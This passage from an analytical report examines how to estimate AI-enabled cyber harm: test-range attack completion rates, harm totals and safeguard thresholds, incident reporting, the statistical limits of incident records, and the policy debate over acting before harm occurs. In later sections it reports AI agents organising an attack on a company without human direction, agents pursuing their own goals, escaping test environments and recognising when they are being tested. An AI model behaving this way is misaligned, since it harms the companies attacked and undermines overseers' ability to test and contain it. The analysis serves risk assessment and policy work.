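The 60% comes from a test range, a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos completed the attack in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Anterola and colleagues also list four earlier models, none of which completed it.

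All ten pathways together add $67.9 billion a year, but most of this does not depend on the test. With GPT-5.5's result, the total would be $55.9 billion, and for an AI that never completed the range it would still be $49.9 billion. Most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, where Anterola and colleagues assumed how much AI would help. An attack on critical infrastructure, the subject of much worst-case research, barely affects the total.

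They acknowledge this and call their figures illustrative. They chose the ten baselines to add up to $500 billion, so outside data support the total but not how they divided it. It is also unclear whether success on a test range translates into success against real companies. When they multiplied SaferAI's estimates for the individual steps of an attack, they got a success rate of 8.4% instead of 60%, and they leave the gap as an open question. Part of the explanation may be that SaferAI's step estimates describe attackers without AI. But then 8.4% is also hard to reconcile with their own baseline, in which half of all ransomware attacks on large firms succeed without AI.

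The formula also leaves out the benefit to existing criminals, because it counts only the extra attempts. If AI raises the success rate of phishing from 10% to 12%, the original 80 million attempts should also succeed more often, which would add another $16 billion. On the other hand, the formula leaves out defenders' use of AI. If that prevented half of the added harm from the less skilled crimes, the total would fall to about $43 billion.

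Anterola and colleagues derive a threshold by comparing their total of $67.9 billion with the $1 billion in California's law. The ratio is about 1.5%, so a company would have to keep attackers' effective access below 1.5% of what they would have if the model were open to the public. They note that the comparison is loose, because the law's figure is for a single incident and theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. On their assumptions, ordinary safety filters would leave $39.3 billion of added harm, while restricting the model to vetted customers would leave $0.32 billion. They have no measurements to support the assumed strength of the filters or the vetting.

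Under the minimum trigger they finally propose, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the test range at all within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, rather than once it reached a dollar amount. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose (Clopper–Pearson), a single success still meets that requirement. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25%.

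The opposite error is more worrying. A model that can complete the attack in 5% of runs would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time and look safe. With 60 runs, it would fail all of them less than 5% of the time.

Anterola and colleagues say the trigger would stay the same even if someone revised the harm estimates. This is sensible while the estimates are so uncertain, but it means better incident data would not change when the trigger applies. The data would mainly help people decide who should be allowed to use the model afterwards.

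### Checking predictions against losses

Murray and colleagues suggest checking any such model against yearly losses. If it predicts that AI will raise damage to ten times the baseline, but consistently measured yearly losses don't change, that is significant evidence against the model and a reason to review its estimates and the factors it includes.

It isn't clear that anyone has published such a comparison. Murray and colleagues say that risk models are hard to validate because there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. There are also few predictions to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found only limited research that gives risk measures or estimates for frontier AI.

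The comparison would be difficult. If AI raised the harm in SaferAI's ransomware scenario tenfold, it would add about $0.9 billion a year, which is less than 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline. That increase would be too small to detect in worldwide totals, so researchers would need figures for that particular crime. Even Anterola and colleagues' $67.9 billion is about 14% of the baseline, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This uncertainty is less of a problem if somebody repeats the same survey every year, because a survey that always misses half of the losses will still show when they double.

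Losses can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that in 2024 the International Monetary Fund put extreme cyber losses at four times their 2017 size. Much of that period came before criminals could easily use chatbots. Researchers should compare new losses with the earlier trend, because otherwise a threat model that predicts an increase could look right by accident.

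If losses stay flat, the model may still be right about how useful AI is to attackers. SaferAI's assumptions about failed safeguards and unchanged defences could be wrong instead, and total losses aren't enough to tell where the error lies. Suppose a model predicts that attempts will triple and the success rate will rise by half, for 4.5 times the damage. Attempts do triple, but better defences halve the success rate, so damage reaches only 1.5 times its earlier level. Someone who saw only the losses would conclude that the model had exaggerated threefold. Someone who also had counts of attempts and successes could see that the model predicted attempts correctly but didn't account for better defences.

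### What companies would have to release

At present, companies mostly publish their most interesting cases. A risk model also needs plain counts, including counts of attacks that failed.

| Use in the risk model | What companies would have to release |
|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios | All misuse cases by type of attack and attacker, with a rule for what counts as one case |
| Breaking an attack into steps | How many attackers tried each step with AI, how many failed at it and how long it took |
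| Setting baseline rates | Attempts, failures and successes from before attackers used AI, and how many customers the company was watching |
| Estimating uplift | Outcomes of similar attacks with and without AI, and how many attempts at misuse the safeguards blocked |
| Checking predictions | The same counts every year, with the same definitions |

Suppose an AI company reports that 20 users broke into other people's networks with its model's help. The model seems very useful to attackers if 40 users tried, and nearly useless if 4,000 did. But if safeguards blocked 3,900 of those 4,000, then 20 of the remaining 100 succeeded, so the model is dangerous and the safeguards are preventing most of the harm. A reader who knows only about the 20 successes can't tell which of these situations is the real one.

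It would also help to know how many blocked users switched to a competitor's model, as the platform behind the virus request in Anthropic's report did.

A count of blocked cases doesn't include misuse that nobody detected. A company can estimate how much it misses by having testers pose as attackers and recording how many get through. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% get through, it would need about 200 independent attempts, all of them blocked. This would be only a rough check of the target that Anterola and colleagues derived, because their 1.5% is a share of harm and the attackers who get through may be the most dangerous.

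The legal risk of keeping a record of harm, described earlier, is probably a bigger obstacle to releasing such data than the usual concern that the data could help attackers. An attacker would learn much less from yearly counts than from the detailed case reports that companies already publish.

AI companies couldn't provide everything in the table, because security firms, insurers, victims and the police hold most of the information about ordinary attacks and final losses. Google's researchers could combine records of attempts to use AI with records of real breaches only because the company also owns Mandiant. SaferAI's team suggests using similarly restricted data in future work. Unless Google releases at least the counts, outsiders can't check whether the seven attack types and the expensive steps follow from its records.

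## Whether ordinary incidents can tell us about extreme ones

Complete counts from every company would still mostly describe phishing, fraud and break-ins, because those are nearly all that attackers have done with AI so far. To judge the risk of a disaster from them, a researcher has to make a further inference, which has four premises:

1. Recorded cases show how attackers behave.
2. Recorded cases are representative of all cases.
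3. Severe attacks are larger versions of ordinary ones.
4. Attackers and AI models will not change much.

None of the four is entirely true, though they are much closer to true for some kinds of harm than for others. If all four were true, researchers could predict disasters much as a car insurer predicts next year's claims.

### What the records show about attackers

Public databases contain much less about attackers than AI companies' own records do. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are deliberate: someone builds a system to do harm, misuses an ordinary one, or attacks one. The other three are unintended: the AI makes errors, the people supervising it fail to correct them,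 or it works as designed but does damage where it is used. Starbucks, for example, used an algorithm to match shifts to predicted customer numbers, which left workers with hours that changed constantly and at short notice.

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 cases. AI errors contributed to 89 of them. In 48, she couldn't tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built a model to do harm. The difference matters for prevention because a developer can make its own model refuse harmful requests but can't do the same to a model that a criminal built.

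The database is better evidence of how security researchers compromise AI systems than of how criminals do, because most of the attacks in it took place in experiments. In one experiment, researchers found that they could make a Tesla on autopilot accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. Attackers outside the laboratory often just wanted to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

### Who gets caught and who gets published

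The record of incidents is unrepresentative for three reasons. First, it contains only detected cases. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and 10 experts misuse a model, and the company catches half of the amateurs and a tenth of the experts. Its files then contain 500 amateurs and one expert. Experts make up 1% of the attackers but only 0.2% of the files, and they are probably the people most able to cause a disaster.

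Disrupting an operation also hides what would have happened next. Statisticians call this censoring. If a patient drops out of a medical trial after two years, the doctors know only that he lived for at least two years. If a company bans an attacker after two break-ins, it knows only that he would have managed at least two. If companies stop the most alarming operations fastest, the worst attackers may look like the least harmful ones. Scaling the numbers up can't correct for this, because some of the operations would have failed anyway.

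Finally, people publish the cases that get attention. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database depends on journalists, so it contains too many incidents that are striking or fit current debates. It also omits harms that don't happen as separate events, such as the effect on students of relying too much on AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly says that databases relying on voluntary reports may contain the best-publicised events instead of the most likely or most severe.

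The record looks too mild because it misses the experts and because operations were cut short, while selecting striking cases makes it look too dramatic. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

### What experts name and what newspapers report

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers mention in the documentation of models on Hugging Face with a list of 967 risks from the research literature and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

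| Type of harm | Share of risks developers name | Share of risks researchers name | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias, toxic content and technical failures make up the rest, which is about half of the recorded harms and about four-fifths of what developers name.

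Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation, probably because these depend on unpredictable human behaviour. The evidence for developers is fairly good, although 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others and the comparison includes the copies. For researchers, the gap on malicious use is only five percentage points.

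Rao and colleagues also interpret similar gaps in opposite ways. They call it a blind spot when researchers name a risk less often than it appears in the news, but forward-looking when researchers name one more often, as with socioeconomic harm. Their reason is that such harms develop slowly and journalists tend to miss them. Both readings are plausible, but we can't tell from the incident data which is right, because they depend on a prior view of which harms the news fails to cover.

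The same problem arises with compromised systems. Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them account for 6% of the risks researchers name but only 1% of recorded harms. Researchers may be exaggerating, or most successful attacks may stay secret. These percentages are shares of mentions and news stories and don't measure severity, so a scam that costs one family its savings counts as much as a worm that shuts down a port.

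### What three quiet years can rule out

The absence of disasters is also data. Suppose that AI able to help attackers has been widely available for three years and nobody has caused a catastrophe with it. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−3λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 ÷ 3 = about 1

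Three years without a catastrophe can't rule out a rate of nearly one a year. Ten such years would lower the upper bound on the rate to 0.3 a year, and lowering it to one a century would take 300 years.

The bound is the highest rate that this test doesn't reject, so quoting it as an estimate would be a mistake. Three years without a catastrophe are good evidence against a forecast of yearly catastrophes, but hardly any evidence about more moderate forecasts. Someone who initially thought that one a year and one a century were equally likely should now give the higher rate a chance of only about 5%. If the choice is between one a decade and one a century, the same three years reduce the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 43%.

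The calculation also assumes a constant rate. If the danger began only when models reached the level of Claude Mythos in April 2026, the earlier years don't count as evidence of the current rate. Eight months without a catastrophe since then would put the upper bound at about 4.5 a year.

### How quickly large losses become rare

Another approach is to start from large attacks that have happened and extrapolate to larger ones. Researchers often do this with a power law, in which the share of events above a given size falls by the same factor each time the size is multiplied by ten. For attacks that cause more than $1 billion in losses, the formula is:

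share that exceed x = ($1 billion ÷ x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The last column below uses an illustrative rate of one attack with losses above $1 billion every two years.

| Exponent | Share exceeding $100 billion | One attack above $100 billion every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 20,000 years |
| 1 | 1% | 200 years |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20 years |

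The answers are a thousandfold apart, and we can't tell from a small dataset which is closest to the truth. With ten attacks above $1 billion and a best estimate of 1 for the exponent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.7. The share of such attacks exceeding $100 billion could then be anything from 10% to 0.04%.

Averages are even less reliable. With an exponent of 0.5, the average loss depends on the largest possible loss. If no attack can do more than $100 billion of damage, the average attack above $1 billion costs $10 billion. If the limit is $10 trillion, the average is $100 billion. So a policy based on expected yearly harm may depend mostly on an assumption about attacks nobody has seen.

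*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A report that gave only the middle row of the table would look reasonable, but its estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 in one direction or 100 in the other.

### When a disaster isn't a bigger crime

Any such extrapolation also assumes that small and large attacks follow the same law. This seems reasonable when the total harm is the sum of many separate incidents. If AI doubles the number of successful frauds, losses will roughly double, and records of ordinary incidents are the right evidence.

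Extrapolating from ordinary incidents is much less reasonable for a single huge attack, which may need something that ordinary attacks don't. GovAI's blackout scenario requires attackers to coordinate operations against dozens or hundreds of targets, which a criminal breaking into one company never has to do. Similarly, the two destructive worms of 2017 depended on leaked exploits that ordinary criminals couldn't have written.

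A disaster could also come from many small failures with one cause. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that a small number of models underlies applications in healthcare, finance, education and other sectors, so a single fault can spread to all of those applications. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses if they process information in similar ways. Years of records of unrelated failures at individual hospitals or banks might not reveal a fault that affects thousands of them on the same day.

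### When the models change

Steady progress in AI can suddenly change how often attacks succeed. An attack with ten steps, each of which works half the time, succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If a better model raises every step to 90%, the attack succeeds about 35% of the time. Earlier incident data would show many failures and hardly any successes, so a forecaster might reasonably conclude that the attack was impractical.

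Something like this happened on the simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues used, where Claude Mythos often completed an attack that four earlier models never completed.

A jump in test results doesn't necessarily lead to a jump in attacks. If AI can't help with a severe bottleneck, nearly all attempts will still fail.

Control incidents are the clearest case of a record going out of date. In Rao and colleagues' data, AI systems pursuing their own goals account for less than 1% of recorded harms up to January 2025. That category is probably the closest to what happened in the summer of 2026, although those agents seem to have been trying to complete their tasks. A forecaster relying on that figure would have had very little warning of the 2026 events.

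### What a single incident can prove

Incidents support some conclusions much better than others. One case is enough to show that something can happen. The attack on Hugging Face proved that hundreds of AI agents can organise an attack on a real company without a human directing them. Selection bias doesn't weaken this conclusion, because showing that something is possible doesn't require a representative sample. It even helps that companies tend to publish their strangest cases.

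An incident can also show that a supposed barrier no longer exists. A lone activist with stolen AI access got into at least 14 organisations, which made it hard to argue that a broad hacking campaign needs a team. UK AISI's tests also cast doubt on the assumption that a model with modern safety training will leave outsiders alone without being told to.

Many safety plans rely on human supervision, and Hoffmann describes a case in which it failed. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to sit an English test for a British visa. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have cast doubt on the software itself. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, yet they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. The case shows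 that two reviewers may fail to stop an obviously faulty system, but not how often this happens.

Incidents also give a minimum for how much harm has occurred. If investigators find that thieves stole 300,000 identity records, the true total is at least that high, even if other thefts remain hidden.

An ordinary incident can tell us about a potential disaster only if it happened roughly as described and the safeguard that failed is the one that matters for that disaster. For example, an agent's escape from a badly configured test does not show that it could escape from a well-guarded one.

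### The case for acting on observed harm

Governments have to make decisions before these questions are settled, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to arrive and hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

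Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known case against drastic early action. Both contributed to Bengio's report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that policymakers should make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right and deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from shocks. They think drastic interventions to keep superintelligent AI under control could make matters much worse.

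Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 with an essay on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention. In its subtitle, they urge readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance". *At a glance*, an index of their essays, lists it along with a 2024 essay in whose title they describe probabilities of existential risk from AI as too unreliable to inform policy.

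The calculations above support them on that point. If the data are compatible with both one huge attack every 20 years and one every 20,000, a government that bases policy on a single estimate is mostly guessing. Resilience doesn't require an estimate, since a hospital that can work on paper for a week is better off after a ransomware attack, an AI-enabled worm or an ordinary power cut. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, says policymakers should react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

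Observed harms also affect people already. Hoffmann found that harm so far correlates only weakly with a model's capability. Arkansas used a simple algorithm to allocate home care to disabled people, and errors in it gave wrong results to more than 19% of those in the programme. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models would not have helped these people.

A related argument, about marginal risk, is that restricting a new model burdens legitimate users and protects nobody if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or last year's open model. This argument is good for any single model but weaker for a series of releases, as Wallace and colleagues warned.

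### The case for acting before harm occurs

People on the other side can accept that the probabilities are unreliable and still argue that evidence from incidents may arrive too late to be useful. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. A government that starts drafting a law after the first catastrophe will therefore be regulating much more capable models by the time it finishes.

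Biological weapons are the hardest case for anyone who wants to wait for evidence from incidents. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Records of AI-assisted fraud, however many, can't tell us how likely an engineered virus is, and the first informative incident could be the disaster. The reply also argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, have already failed or soon will. That would be a reason to doubt their estimate of what AI will be able to do, but it wouldn't show that catastrophe is likely.

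In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found that models from mid-2025 didn't clearly help novices complete the practical work. A critic can say that the safeguards restricted legitimate scientists for little benefit. The companies can reply that they had to decide long before the results came out in 2026, and that the trial was too small to exclude a substantial effect.

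The main question is whether there will be a warning before extreme harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's index summarises one of their essays with the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If that is right, harm will grow gradually, and governments can see it in the incident record and respond in time. But if an attack can go from nearly always failing to often succeeding within one generation of models, the record will look reassuring until it is too late. Gradual growth seems the better assumption for fraud and ordinary hacking, because many criminals are already trying and their successes soon show up as losses. The jump on the simulated network is a reason to doubt that assumption for attacks that need many difficult steps to work together.

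Both sides want better evidence. Hoffmann calls for mandatory incident reporting, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, asks policymakers to establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. Better reporting would show sooner which barriers have fallen, but it couldn't measure the rate of catastrophes, because that would require either several catastrophes or centuries without one.

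Some developers have adopted if-then commitments, a partial solution that Bengio and colleagues describe. A company promises in advance to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. It doesn't have to estimate the probability of a disaster or wait until someone is harmed. The weakness is that the trigger depends on tests, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Incidents could serve as triggers too. A company that assumes its agents can't leave a test environment could promise to stop testing and rebuild its containment after the first escape, without estimating how often escapes will happen.
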